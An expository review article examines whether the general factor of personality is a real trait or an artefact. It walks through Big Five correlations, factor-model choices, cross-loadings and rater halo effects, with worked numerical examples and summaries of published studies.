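# The General Factor of Personality: Real Trait or Product of Evaluation

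## The Big Five, their correlations and the claim of a general factor

The general factor of personality (GFP) is a single dimension that some psychologists infer from the correlations among personality traits. People who rate themselves as more hard-working than average also tend, to a modest degree, to rate themselves as kinder, calmer, more outgoing and more curious. Most psychologists who work on the question accept that this pattern exists, because it appears in hundreds of samples, but they disagree about its source. Proponents of the GFP argue that a real characteristic of the person, usually called social effectiveness, raises the desirable traits together. Critics argue that raters' overall opinions, flattering wording, overlapping questionnaires or the statistical methods would produce much the same correlations even if no such trait existed.

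### Five traits and how psychologists measure them

The debate is mostly about the Big Five, the broad traits that personality researchers had largely settled on by the 1990s. Researchers identified these traits by studying the words people use to describe themselves and one another. People described as "hard-working" are usually also described as "prepared", and seldom as "messy", so the three words belong under one trait. The sample statements below come from the Big Five Inventory, a widely used questionnaire.

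| Trait | What it covers | Sample statement ("I see myself as someone who ...") |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Curiosity, creativity, willingness to entertain new ideas | "is curious about many different things" |
| Conscientiousness | Self-control, diligence, attention to detail | "does a thorough job" |
| Extraversion | Sociability, energy, boldness | "is talkative" |
| Agreeableness | Kindness, helpfulness, willingness to cooperate | "is helpful and unselfish with others" |
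| Neuroticism | Proneness to anxiety, irritability and low mood | "worries a lot" |

The inventory has 44 such statements. In *Regional Personality Differences in Great Britain*, 386,375 respondents rated each one from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Their averages were 3.74 for agreeableness and 3.65 for conscientiousness, both above the midpoint of 3. Some statements describe the low end of a trait. "Tends to be quiet", for example, belongs to extraversion, so psychologists reverse its score, changing a 2 to a 4, before they average a person's answers into a trait score. Neuroticism is the only one of the five traits whose high end is the less desirable one. Its low end is called emotional stability, and when neuroticism is reversed in the same way, all five traits run from less to more desirable.

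### Correlations, factors and loadings

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two scores go together across people. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. If two traits correlate at .30, people one standard deviation above average on one are, on average, .30 standard deviations above average on the other. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance the two scores have in common, in this case 9%.

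A factor is an unobserved variable that researchers infer from a set of correlations, and a loading is the strength of its relation to a measured score. The model behind both terms is one line of algebra:

score = loading × factor + remainder

The remainder is specific to that score. If the remainders are uncorrelated, the correlation between two scores must equal the product of their loadings. In *Validity evidence of two short scales measuring the Big Five personality factors*, 554 respondents rated themselves on pairs of opposite adjectives. Three pairs measured extraversion: extraverted/timid, with a loading of .69, communicative/silent, with .87, and sociable/reserved, with .69. Multiplying the loadings two at a time gives .60, .60 and .48, which average .56. The study found the same average correlation among the three pairs.

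The algebra does not determine what the factor is. Anything that shifts several answers together will appear as a factor, whether it is a trait or a habit of answering. The statements "does a thorough job" and "can be somewhat careless" measure conscientiousness from opposite ends, so a respondent of moderate conscientiousness who answered accurately would give both a 3.

Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with statements, or to avoid agreeing with them, regardless of their content. A strongly acquiescent respondent marks 5 for both "thorough" and "careless". Reverse-scoring changes the second answer to 1, so the average is 3, which is the correct score. Socially desirable responding means answering so as to look good, whether deliberately or not. The same respondent, answering this way, marks 5 for "thorough" and 1 for "careless". Reverse-scoring changes the 1 to 5, so the average is 5.

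A questionnaire with equal numbers of statements pointing to the high and low ends of each trait cancels acquiescence but not socially desirable responding. If some people describe themselves more flatteringly than others, their scores rise on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and fall on neuroticism, which is the pattern of the GFP. Acquiescence on a badly balanced questionnaire, where nearly every statement points to the high end of its trait, raises neuroticism along with the rest. This would push neuroticism's correlations with the other traits upward, whereas a GFP requires them to be negative.

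### How the general factor was proposed

In 1915 Edward Webb found a general factor in ratings of boys and young men and called it *w*, for will, to match *g*, the general factor of cognitive ability (Dunkel, van der Linden and colleagues, 2021, *The General Factor of Personality as Ego-Resiliency*). Over the following decades most researchers treated the basic traits as independent, but in 2003 Willem Hofstee revived the idea of a single overall dimension.

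Evidence against independence had by then been in print for some years. In 1997 John Digman gathered 14 correlation matrices, tables of the correlations between each pair of Big Five traits, covering 4,496 people. The average correlation was .26. The book chapter *The Overall Strength of the GFP (2017)* lists who did the rating: teachers rated students in five of the samples, peers rated one another in two, and the other seven used questionnaires and self-ratings. Because half the matrices come from people rating someone else, self-flattery alone cannot explain the correlations, though a teacher's general liking for a pupil still could. Digman inferred two broad traits from the data, which later authors named Stability (agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism) and Plasticity (extraversion and openness). The matrices are now a public dataset in metaSEM, a package for the statistical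 language R, and several later analyses use them.

In 2007, Janek Musek, a psychologist at the University of Ljubljana, proposed a single factor above the two broad traits, in a study he revisits in *The General Factor of Personality* (Musek, 2017). He analysed three samples, each with a different Big Five questionnaire, and in each he found a strong first factor on which all five traits loaded in the desirable direction. He named it the GFP, or "the Big One", and drew personality as a pyramid with the GFP at the top, Stability and Plasticity below it and the Big Five below them.

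Rushton and Irwing (2008), in *A General Factor of Personality (GFP) from two meta-analyses*, fitted that pyramid to Digman's 14 matrices. Conscientiousness, emotional stability and agreeableness had loadings of .61 to .70 on Stability. Openness and extraversion had loadings of .55 and .77 on Plasticity, and Stability and Plasticity each had a loading of .67 on the GFP. Squaring .67 gives the much-repeated figure that the GFP explains 45% of the variance, but this is the variance in Stability and Plasticity. The GFP explains less of the variance in the Big Five themselves. Multiplying the loadings down the pyramid and squaring the result gives 14% for openness (.67 × .55, squared), 27% for extraversion and values in between for the other three.

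A second analysis in the same paper, of a matrix that Mount and colleagues had published in 2005, gave 44%. Rushton and Irwing concluded that a factor this strong, in models that fit well and replicate, is unlikely to come from artefacts or habits of responding. That does not follow, because a habit of giving flattering answers, common to all the samples, would fit and replicate just as well. The GFP also only restates the single correlation between the two broad traits, here .45. In all 21 datasets that *The Overall Strength of the GFP* covers, a model in which Stability and Plasticity correlate fits exactly as well as one that places a GFP above them.

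### Reading a matrix

The largest body of evidence is a meta-analysis by van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker (2010), *The General Factor of Personality*, published with a study of job performance. It pooled 212 correlation matrices from 144,117 people. In the table below, the average observed correlations are above the diagonal, and the same correlations after statistical correction are below it. Neuroticism appears as emotional stability, with the signs of its correlations reversed.

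| | Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | Emotional stability | Extraversion | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | – | .31 | .32 | .21 | .14 |
| Agreeableness | .43 | – | .26 | .18 | .14 |
| Emotional stability | .43 | .36 | – | .26 | .12 |
| Extraversion | .29 | .26 | .36 | – | .31 |
| Openness | .20 | .21 | .17 | .43 | – |

The top row shows a correlation of .31 between conscientiousness and agreeableness. The claim of a GFP rests entirely on the fact that every correlation is positive. The observed correlations are small, averaging .23. Even at the largest, .32, two traits share only about 10% of their variance.

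The corrected correlations average .31. Most of the increase comes from allowing for unreliability, the random error in any short questionnaire, which lowers observed correlations. Openness and extraversion, for example, had average reliabilities of .75 and .80 and an observed correlation of .31. Dividing that correlation by the square root of .75 × .80 raises it to .40, and an allowance for samples that vary less than the general population raises it further to .43. The correction is standard, but it removes only the effect of random error. People who flatter themselves do so consistently across statements, and the correction enlarges the part of the correlation that comes from this along with the rest.

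A single factor reproduces some of the correlations in this table closely but underestimates the one between extraversion and openness. Van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap Between the General Factor of Personality and Emotional Intelligence*, extracted such a factor from the observed correlations together with scores on ability tests of emotional intelligence, which loaded on it only weakly. The Big Five loadings were .54 for conscientiousness, .52 for emotional stability, .49 for agreeableness, .47 for extraversion and .36 for openness. The factor predicts that two traits correlate at the product of their loadings. This gives .25 for agreeableness and emotional stability and .24 for extraversion and emotional stability, and both observed correlations are .26. For extraversion and openness it gives .17, but the observed correlation is .31. Those two traits have something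 in common that the other three lack, which is the main reason many researchers put Plasticity between the Big Five and any general factor.

The correlations also vary a good deal around these averages. For openness and conscientiousness, the 2010 meta-analysis estimates that the middle 80% of true correlations across populations and questionnaires lie between −.06 and .46. *Meta-Analytic Five-Factor Model Personality Intercorrelations*, a study of 44 such pooled matrices, attributes the differences mainly to which questionnaire people fill in and whether they rate themselves or someone else.

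The correlations among the traits also depend on the length of the questionnaire. *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories* reports an average correlation, ignoring sign, of .33 on the 44-item version, .18 when only ten of those items were scored, and .10 on a separate ten-item form. Much of this drop is probably due to unreliability again, since two items measure a trait poorly (the reliability of agreeableness on the ten extracted items was .14).

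The estimated strength of the general factor also depends on how many narrower factors the analyst places beneath it. *The Overall Strength of the GFP* uses a coefficient called omega hierarchical, the share of variance in a total score that a general factor accounts for. With three narrower factors, the coefficient ranged from .33, in Digman's data, to .76. Most values were above .50, which the chapter treats as confirmation that the GFP is substantial. With two narrower factors, the range was .07 to .67. In one dataset of 51,410 people, the coefficient was .61 with three narrower factors and .36 with two.

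Musek correlated the Big Five with and without holding constant each person's score on a social desirability scale. Controlling for social desirability lowered the average correlation only from .23 to .20. Almost all of the drop was in the correlations among agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability. The correlation between agreeableness and emotional stability, for example, fell from .44 to .34, while extraversion's correlations barely changed. Musek takes this as evidence that social desirability does not account for the GFP, and it does count against the claim that the factor is nothing but socially desirable responding. But if the scale captures only part of that tendency, the rest still affects the correlations. Musek also thinks that social desirability scales measure a personality trait more than a style of responding. If he is right, holding them constant also removes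 some real personality differences, and the result is weak evidence either way. Openness loaded only .16 on the general factor before the adjustment, so the factor was hardly general in this sample.

### High and low scorers

Proponents describe the high scorer as open-minded, hard-working, sociable, friendly and even-tempered, and the low scorer as the opposite. Musek considers the dimension the scientific counterpart of the everyday contrast between a "good" and a "difficult" personality. In their paper on emotional intelligence, van der Linden and colleagues stress reputation, arguing that people high on the GFP behave in ways that others approve of and so are more likely to become somebody's partner, colleague or boss. Their example is an employee who expresses anger at a manager in an acceptable way instead of flying into a rage. Dunkel and colleagues emphasize flexibility, such as being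 restrained at a funeral and relaxed at a party. A more recent analysis, *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026), also includes intelligence, creativity and darker traits such as narcissism, and interprets the common factor as positive psychosocial adjustment.

These portraits are more definite than the data support. Given the loadings above, a person one standard deviation above the mean on the GFP would, on average, score about half a standard deviation above the mean on conscientiousness and about a third above it on openness. Many people with high general scores will be shy, incurious or chronically late.

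### Six possible sources of the correlations

The Big Five may correlate because people really differ in some common trait, such as skill in dealing with others, that affects their behaviour in all five domains. A rater who thinks well of someone may let that opinion influence every answer, whether it is a teacher rating a pupil or a person rating themselves. The wording of the items may also contribute, because some are flattering ("does a thorough job"), others are unflattering ("can be somewhat careless"), and people differ in how readily they accept praise or admit to faults. Job applicants and others with something to gain may fake their answers. Questionnaire scales may overlap, so that a facet like enthusiasm, which belongs partly to extraversion and partly to agreeableness, makes the two traits correlate even if nothing else does. Lastly, the general factor may result from the choice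 of statistical model. In *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, Revelle (2024) argues that psychologists have been too quick to treat hierarchies of this kind as real.

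## How the choice of factor model creates or removes a general factor

Of the six possible sources, the statistical model is the easiest to examine, because analysts can apply several standard methods to the same table of correlations and compare the results. They get general factors of very different strength, and sometimes none.

### Three measures of the same correlations

Suppose a questionnaire has one scale for each of the Big Five, with neuroticism reverse-scored, and every pair of scales correlates .20, slightly below the average of .23 in the largest meta-analysis.

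One way to measure the general factor is to compute the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scales that captures as much of their total variance as possible. Each standardized scale has a variance of 1, so the total is 5. When all the correlations are equal, the variance of the first component is

1 + (number of scales − 1) × correlation = 1 + 4 × .20 = 1.8

which is 36% of 5. A common factor, by contrast, covers only what the scales share. Two scales with equal loadings correlate at the square of the loading, so each loading must be √.20, or .447, and the factor accounts for 20% of the variance in each scale.

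Omega hierarchical, the general factor's share of the variance in the total of the five scales, is higher than either figure:

(sum of the general loadings)² ÷ variance of the total = (5 × .447)² ÷ (5 + 20 × .20) = 5 ÷ 9 = .56

An author could therefore report that the general factor explains 20%, 36% or 56% of the variance, and each figure would be correct for a different question. The 36% is the most misleading, because the first component explains some of the variance even when the scales are uncorrelated. With five uncorrelated scales the formula gives 1, which is 20% of the variance. Omega hierarchical has no such minimum, but it rises with the number of scales, because variance specific to individual scales makes up less of the variance in a longer total. Ten scales that all correlate .20 give an omega hierarchical of .71, although the general factor still explains only 20% of the variance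 in each scale.

The first component also fails to distinguish a general factor from separate clusters. In *A methodological critique of claims for a general factor of personality*, a 2010 talk whose argument they published in full in 2013, Revelle and Wilt constructed four artificial sets of six items. Each set has two groups of three items and an average correlation of .30.

| Correlation within groups | Correlation between groups | First component | Omega hierarchical |
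|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | .30 | 42% | .72 |
| .45 | .20 | 42% | .49 |
| .60 | .10 | 42% | .25 |
| .75 | .00 | 42% | .00 |

In the bottom row, the two groups of items are unrelated, so no factor is common to all six items, but the first component is as large as in the top row.

The same thing happens with real data. Proponents often compare the GFP to *g*, the general factor of cognitive ability, so Revelle and Wilt analyzed eight personality matrices that proponents had used as evidence, along with five collections of ability tests. The first component accounted for an average of 42% of the variance in the personality data and 44% in the ability data, so the two look alike by that measure. But omega hierarchical averaged .38 for personality and .73 for ability.

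Part of that gap comes from the number of measures. The ability collections had between 9 and 24 tests, while most of the personality matrices had only five scales, and having more measures raises omega hierarchical. But the first component must explain at least 20% of the variance with five scales and only 4% with 24 tests, which makes the general factor look stronger in the personality data. The average share of variance that the general factor explains in each measure does not grow with the number of measures. It was 16% for personality and 33% for ability, so by that standard the GFP is about half as strong as *g*.

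### Higher-order and bifactor models

To calculate omega hierarchical, an analyst must separate the general factor from the narrower factors, and two models for doing this are common. In a higher-order model, such as Rushton and Irwing's pyramid, the general factor affects items only through the traits, so an item's loading on the general factor is the product of the loadings on the path between them. In a bifactor model, every item loads directly on the general factor and on one narrower factor, which represents what the items of that trait share beyond the general factor.

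Analysts can convert a higher-order model into bifactor form by multiplying the loadings in this way, a step known as the Schmid–Leiman transformation. The reverse is not always possible. In a higher-order model, all the items of one trait must have the same ratio of general to trait-specific influence, because the general factor reaches them by the same route. A bifactor model drops this restriction, so one agreeableness item can load heavily on the general factor and another hardly at all. It therefore always fits at least as well, and this is a weak recommendation, since the extra freedom can also absorb correlations that come from flattering answers or from acquiescence. (Clinical researchers have the same argument about symptoms of mental disorder.)

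Revelle and Wilt (2009), in *Is there a general factor of personality?*, show how much omega hierarchical depends on the number of narrower factors. They analysed the Multidimensional Personality Questionnaire, whose 11 scales include wellbeing, aggression and traditionalism. Omega hierarchical was .53 with three narrower factors and .17 with two. A simpler estimate, based on splitting the scales into the two least related halves, gave .10.

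The loadings explain the high figure. In the solution with three narrower factors, the general factor was identical to one of them, a cluster of stress reaction, alienation, aggression and low wellbeing. Its loadings on five of the 11 scales were between 0 and .1. The factor labelled general was in effect a narrower factor of bad moods and bad relations with other people.

Standard software can do this even when there is no general factor. In Revelle and Wilt (2012), *On when a factor is a general factor*, a simulation generated nine items from three uncorrelated factors, so the true value of omega hierarchical was zero. An exploratory analysis, which lets the data determine the loadings, gave an estimate of .46, and a confirmatory analysis, which fixes the pattern of loadings in advance, gave .53. Again the general factor had merged with one of the three narrower ones. Across their simulations,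 both methods overestimated omega hierarchical by roughly .2 to .4 when the true value was below .3. An estimate of .38, the average for the personality data, could therefore be accurate or could come from a true value close to zero. An analyst can't tell which from the coefficient alone and has to check whether the general factor loads on all the traits.

### Which end of a scale is up

A general factor requires positive correlations, and researchers can make a negative correlation positive by reversing a scale. Revelle and Wilt showed how this can mislead, using 24 artificial items spaced evenly around a circle to represent two independent traits and blends of them. Each item had an opposite, so positive and negative correlations cancelled and omega hierarchical was .03. When they reversed the 12 items in one half of the circle, all 24 lay in the other half, where most pairs correlate positively,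 and omega hierarchical rose to .85.

This objection is weaker against the Big Five than against longer questionnaires. Five traits have ten correlations among them, each of which can be positive or negative, giving 1,024 possible patterns of signs. Reversing traits could make all ten correlations positive in only 16 of those patterns. Proponents also choose the direction of each trait beforehand, by asking which end people consider desirable. They have much more freedom with scales such as traditionalism or harm avoidance, where the desirable end is a matter of opinion.

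### A general factor above only two traits

Many studies place the GFP above Stability and Plasticity, but this model is not identified, meaning that the data do not determine a single value for each of its unknowns, however large the sample. The two traits have only one correlation between them, while the model needs two loadings, and the only requirement is that the product of the loadings equal the correlation. If the correlation is .45, the loadings could be .67 and .67, .90 and .50, or 1.00 and .45. All three pairs fit perfectly, although the last makes the general factor identical to one of the two traits.

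The correlation between two traits can't determine both of their loadings on a general factor, so researchers usually assume that the loadings are equal. The general factor's share of each trait's variance then equals the correlation between the traits, as with Rushton and Irwing's 45%. Revelle and Wilt show in their 2010 talk how much this assumption affects the estimated strength of the general factor. For six variables in two clusters whose factors correlated at about .1, loadings of .3 and .3 gave an omega hierarchical of .09, loadings of 1 and .1 gave .41, and loadings of .1 and 1 gave .36, all with identical fit.

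Adding a third narrower factor would solve the problem, but a study with only five scale scores has too few correlations to estimate it. Five scales give ten correlations, while a model with two narrower factors has nine unknowns and a model with three has twelve. *The Overall Strength of the GFP* reports a value of .33 for Digman's matrices using three narrower factors, so that value depends on the software's conventions as well as on the data.

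Defenders have answered this objection with longer questionnaires. Rushton and Irwing (2009), in *A general factor of personality in the Comrey Personality Scales*, analysed samples of 746 and 2,097 people on a questionnaire with eight primary traits. They placed three broad factors (extraversion, conscientiousness and empathy) above the eight traits and the GFP above those three, which are enough to identify it. They reported that the GFP explained 41% of the reliable variance.

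That answers the objection about identification, but the 41% is the share of variance explained in the three broad factors. For the eight scales, Revelle and Wilt calculated that the general factor explained 8% of the variance, with an omega hierarchical of .27. Similarly, in an analysis of 628,640 people who answered a Big Five questionnaire online, it explained 57% of the variance in Stability and Plasticity but only 15% of the variance in the scales. The researchers attributed the difference to measurement error. But Big Five scales had reliabilities above .80 in a similar data set of 6,412 people, so error can hardly account for so large a difference, and most of the variance the general factor leaves unexplained belongs to the separate traits.

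### Items that belong to two traits

The indices and models above all begin from correlations between scales, but two scales can correlate even if the traits behind them do not. Let A and B be two uncorrelated traits, each with a variance of 1. Suppose that the items written for A also pick up a little of B, and the other way round:

scale A = .6 × A + .2 × B

scale B = .2 × A + .6 × B

Suppose scales A and B each load .6 on their own trait and .2 on the other's, and the two traits are uncorrelated. Leaving out random error, the scales have a covariance of .6 × .2 + .2 × .6 = .24 and a variance of .36 + .04 = .40 each, so they correlate at .24 / .40 = .60. An analyst who assumed that each scale measured only its own trait would wrongly conclude that the traits were closely related, and might then infer a general factor.

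Cross-loadings of .1 instead of .2 would be enough to produce the correlations in the literature. They give a correlation of .32 between the scales, and the corrected average in the largest meta-analysis is .31. The two cross-loadings must have the same sign, however. If scale A loaded .2 on trait B while scale B loaded −.2 on trait A, the two contributions would cancel and the scales would not correlate.

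In *Higher-order factors of personality*, Ashton, Lee and colleagues (2009) proposed this as a general explanation of the correlations among the Big Five. They called items or facets that combine two traits in the same direction "same-signed blends". They also explained why scale scores cannot test the idea. If every item of A had the loadings above, the correlations among items would be the same as those among pure items of two traits that correlate .60. The two accounts predict different correlations only if some items are purer than others, so a test needs data below the level of the Big Five.

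Ashton and colleagues ran such a test with the Big Five Aspect Scales, which divide each trait into two narrower parts. In three samples, a model with blended variables fitted better than a model with higher-order factors. They also used the HEXACO inventory, which measures six traits, and found a set of markers for the six that did not correlate with one another. This second result is harder to explain with a higher-order model. If a general factor raised the traits themselves, any good marker of kindness should partly reflect the general factor, and markers of different traits should correlate. However, the researchers selected the markers, and a search through enough scales might find some whose small impurities happen to cancel.

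Richardson, Bates and colleagues (2025), in *Are Higher-Order Constructs in Evolutionary Psychology Attributable to Omitted Cross-Loading Bias?*, used exploratory structural equation modelling, in which every item may load on every factor. The analyst does not have to choose the blended items and can still test how well the model fits. The researchers compared this method with an ordinary confirmatory model, in which each item loads only on its own trait, using 1,805 American adults' ratings of themselves on personality adjectives.

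The exploratory model allowed cross-loadings, and 35 of them exceeded .10, including 14 that exceeded .20. It scored .969 on an index of fit where 1 is perfect and .95 is the usual threshold, while the confirmatory model scored .845. All ten correlations among the Big Five were larger in the confirmatory model, two of them at least twice as large. In the exploratory model, neuroticism and agreeableness were almost uncorrelated, and two of neuroticism's other three correlations were trivial. But for half of the ten pairs, the exploratory correlations were about the same size as those between ordinary scale scores. Most of the literature on the GFP uses scale scores, so its bias is probably smaller than the comparison with the confirmatory model suggests.

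Richardson and colleagues then added a general factor in bifactor form. They conclude that the GFP is probably an artefact of ignored cross-loadings, but the bifactor result is less clear. All but one of the items loaded significantly on the general factor, most of them above .30, and omega hierarchical was .789, just under the .80 that they treat as adequate. However, three of the four neuroticism items loaded below .20, so the factor covered the other four traits but largely missed neuroticism. This is evidence against a general factor of the whole Big Five, but the other four traits still had a good deal in common after the model included cross-loadings.

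Their other two samples show that the method does not remove every general factor. Among 331 teachers, a general factor of self-rated emotional intelligence remained, with an omega hierarchical of .749, and including it reduced the number of cross-loadings above .10 from 28 to 18. Among 661 college students, a general factor also emerged from a questionnaire about planning, family ties and social support, and including it reduced the number of cross-loadings from 15 to 10. However, its omega hierarchical of .527 was too low to justify a single total score. For the Big Five, by contrast, adding a general factor increased the number of cross-loadings by one.

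A defender of the GFP can reasonably reply to the argument from cross-loadings that impurities in the wording of items ought to go in both directions and mostly cancel. A general factor appears only because they mostly favour the desirable end, and this needs an explanation. Perhaps a real common trait shows up a little in every item, or perhaps people who think well of themselves accept every flattering adjective a little more readily. Allowing cross-loadings moves the shared variance from the correlations between traits to the loadings of items, but doesn't identify its source.

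### Cause or summary

Even a strong, well-identified general factor may only summarize the correlations. Psychologists call a factor reflective if it causes the scores, as a fever raises thermometer readings, and formative if it is a sum of them. Revelle illustrates the difference with 19 body measurements of United States Air Force personnel. The measurements, which include arm length and chest diameter, all correlate and yield a general factor of size with an omega hierarchical of .53, higher than the average for personality. This factor is a sum of the measurements and does not cause anyone's arms to be long. Nutrition and growth hormones affect the whole body, so the measurements do have common causes, but the size factor is not one of them.

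Correlations can all be positive without any single common cause. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that ability tests correlate because each draws on many independent mental processes and any two tests share some of them. Much the same idea applies to personality items that blend more than one trait.

If one cause produced the correlations, the general factor's loadings should be similar from study to study. Revelle and Wilt compared the general factors of five Big Five data sets using the congruence coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of loadings are proportional and by convention should exceed .95 for a good match. Three of the ten comparisons exceeded .95. The lowest coefficient, .79, was between two samples that had both filled in the Big Five Inventory, so differences between questionnaires cannot be the whole reason for the poor matches. The coefficient for two sets of ability tests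 was .99. Defenders of the general factor can point out that two samples that took the Comrey scales matched perfectly, so a general factor can replicate well within one questionnaire.

The factor is also poorly determined in each data set, because different sets of factor scores can fit the model equally well. If the scales predict a share R² of the factor's variance, two such sets can correlate as low as 2R² − 1. For ability tests, R² averaged .75, so any two candidates for *g* correlate at least .50. For personality scales, R² averaged .40, so two candidates for the general factor of personality can correlate as low as −.20.

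Model fit cannot establish what the general factor represents. *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales* reports that a model with a general trait and a model with an evaluative factor (how flattering the answers are) fit almost equally well across a set of questionnaires.

Genetic data can test causes more directly. In *Is the General Factor of Personality an Entity?*, Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf (2025) used polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic differences that earlier studies had linked to a trait. Participants in the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing had one score for each of the Big Five. In a subsample of 200, the measured traits yielded a robust general factor, but the five polygenic scores yielded none. In a separate group of 4,533, they compared three models. In the reflective model, genes affect the GFP, and the GFP affects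 the Big Five. In the formative model, genes affect the Big Five separately, and the GFP results from them. The third model combined the two.

All three models fitted well, and the reflective model did best once the comparison rewarded simplicity. Woodley of Menie and colleagues call this weakly consistent with the GFP being a real entity. Even that may be too strong, because the paths from the polygenic scores to the GFP were so small that most could be set to zero, and when paths hardly matter, a comparison that rewards simplicity easily favours the model with fewer of them. The only significant path, from the extraversion score, was negative. People with a genetic tendency towards extraversion therefore scored slightly lower on the GFP, although extraversion is supposed to be part of its high end.

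## The rater's overall opinion: what ratings by several people show

Ratings of the same person by someone else can help show whether the general factor comes from the person being rated or from the rater. Fitting another model to the original answers cannot settle this.

Suppose a company asks each of its managers to rate how organised, kind, calm and inventive one employee is. A manager who likes the employee but has seldom seen them under pressure may still rate them as calm, because that fits the good impression. A manager who dislikes the employee may give low ratings on all four traits. Across the company, the four ratings will then correlate, even if organised people are no kinder than anybody else. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this halo effect in 1920, and researchers also call it evaluative bias. In a self-rating, the rater's overall opinion of the person is close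 to what psychologists call self-esteem.

Experiments confirm that changing a rater's overall opinion of someone changes the ratings. Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025) describe two in *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?* Zimmermann and colleagues recorded volunteers doing a laboratory task, then showed them videos of other people doing the same task. Volunteers who heard that those people had rated them badly gave bad ratings in return. Orehek and colleagues randomly gave people alcohol, a placebo or a control drink, and observers judged the intoxicated people more favourably overall, though no more accurately. Neither team looked at correlations between traits, but a shift in overall opinion should raise them. Adding a second rater would reveal the effect of the insult, which changes only the insulted volunteer's opinion, but not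 the effect of the alcohol, which influences every observer.

### Separating the rater from the person

A multitrait-multimethod design measures several traits using several methods or raters, so researchers can separate the trait's influence from the method's. For example, many people might rate their own agreeableness and conscientiousness, and a friend of each person might rate them on the same two traits. The figures below are invented but realistic.

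| Who rates what | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One rater, both traits | .25 |
| Two raters, the same trait | .40 |
| Two raters, different traits | .05 |

Treat every rating as a sum of three parts:

rating = a × trait + b × rater's overall opinion + remainder

When a person and a friend rate the same trait, their ratings have only the trait in common and correlate at a², so a² = .40. The person's rating of their own agreeableness and the friend's rating of their conscientiousness can correlate only as far as the two traits really do:

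.40 × true correlation = .05, so the true correlation is .05 / .40 = .125

Within one rater, the traits again contribute .05, and the opinion that colours both ratings contributes b²:

.05 + b² = .25, so b² = .20

The rater's opinion therefore produces four fifths of the correlation that an ordinary self-report would show. It accounts for 20% of the variance in each rating, and the trait accounts for 40%. Friends are imperfect judges, and their errors shrink the correlation between different traits in the same proportion as the correlation on a single trait. Dividing by .40 corrects for this, and without that correction the .05 understates how closely the traits are related. If all ten correlations among the Big Five followed this pattern, a general factor would explain 25% of the variance in each scale when one person did all the rating, but 12.5% of the variance that two raters share in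 their ratings of each trait.

The calculation assumes that the friend's overall opinion is unrelated to the person's opinion of themselves, that neither opinion depends on the person's real traits, and that each scale measures only its own trait. (It also assumes that both raters perceive the traits equally well, but this affects only the .20, not the .125.) Small departures from these assumptions are enough to reduce the estimated true correlation to zero. If the two opinions correlated at .20, and each contributed .25 to the correlation within its own rater, they would account for the whole .05 correlation between raters, and agreeableness and conscientiousness would be unrelated.

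The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack points out on his blog, Replication Index, that cross-loadings would have the same effect, because both raters answer the same impure items. In the example, cross-loadings of .04 in each direction would account for the correlation of .05 between raters (2 × .63 × .04).

These errors make the true correlation look too large. It would look too small if a real general trait were apparent only to the person who has it, because the trait would raise people's ratings of themselves but not their friends' ratings of them, and the calculation would count that effect as bias.

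### How much of the correlation belongs to one rater

A correlation of .05 between raters is hard to measure in a single study. In a sample of 400 people, the standard error of a small correlation is about .05, so a result of .05 could easily come from a true value of zero. Sample size is probably one reason the early studies disagreed.

By 2009, three studies with several raters per person had failed to find a general factor: Biesanz and West (2004), who compared different types of observer, DeYoung (2006), and McCrae and colleagues (2008). In *General Factor of Personality From Multitrait-Multimethod Data and Cross-National Twins*, Rushton, Bons and colleagues (2009) attributed Biesanz and West's result to low agreement among the raters. Low agreement does make a general factor harder to detect. If raters agree at .20 instead of .40, a true correlation of .125 appears between raters as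 .025, which would take a sample in the thousands to detect. However, the raters in the studies by DeYoung and by McCrae and colleagues agreed about as well as those in Rushton's own data (.34 on average), so low agreement cannot explain those two results. Riemann and Kandler (2010) and Danay and Ziegler (2011) also found no general factor across raters.

*Separating method factors and higher order traits of the Big Five* (Chang, Connelly and Geeza, 2012) pooled 45 samples in which people rated themselves and were also rated by others. Leising and colleagues report that, on average, different traits correlated at .16 when one informant (someone other than the person being rated) rated both, .04 when two informants each rated one, and .03 when the person rated one and an informant rated the other. So at least three quarters of the correlation within an informant's ratings is specific to that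 informant. Raters usually agree at between .40 and .60 on the same trait. Dividing .03 and .04 by those figures gives true correlations of roughly .05 to .10, far below the .23 found in single-rater questionnaires.

Another meta-analysis, published in 2013, covered 56 samples and 11,941 people. It included ten variables, the Big Five as people rated themselves and the Big Five as somebody else rated them, and estimated each of the 45 correlations between them in a separate meta-analysis. After correction for measurement error, self-ratings and ratings by others correlated at .43 for neuroticism, .59 for extraversion and in between for the other three traits. A model without rater bias fitted badly, with a fit index of .597 against the usual threshold of .95. A model in which each rater's answers could share a bias had an index of .997.

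Once the model allowed for bias, the correlations among the Big Five averaged .12, nearly the same as in the worked example. Stability and Plasticity still correlated at .33, so the author could extract a general factor. Its omega hierarchical was .21, compared with .56 in the earlier five-scale illustration, and the factor explained 3% of the variance in agreeableness and 16% in neuroticism.

These results rule out a GFP as large as the one Rushton and Irwing described, at least among the characteristics that people and their acquaintances agree about. Some positive correlation remains in both meta-analyses, but whether it reflects the person's own personality depends on what the raters have in common. The larger part of the correlation disappears, and whether that part is bias depends on what each rater alone contributes.

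### Bias or private knowledge

*The nature and structure of correlations among Big Five ratings* (Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues, 2009) examined what the rater contributes. Its model included Stability, Plasticity and a halo factor that affects all of a rater's answers. In four multitrait-multimethod analyses, raters agreed moderately about a person's Stability and Plasticity, but halo was mainly specific to each rater. In further studies, halo in self-ratings correlated highly with an established measure of evaluative bias, people's tendency to judge themselves too favourably. This halo was stable over short intervals, so a passing good mood cannot fully explain it. It also correlated more strongly with self-esteem than with self-ratings of the Big Five.

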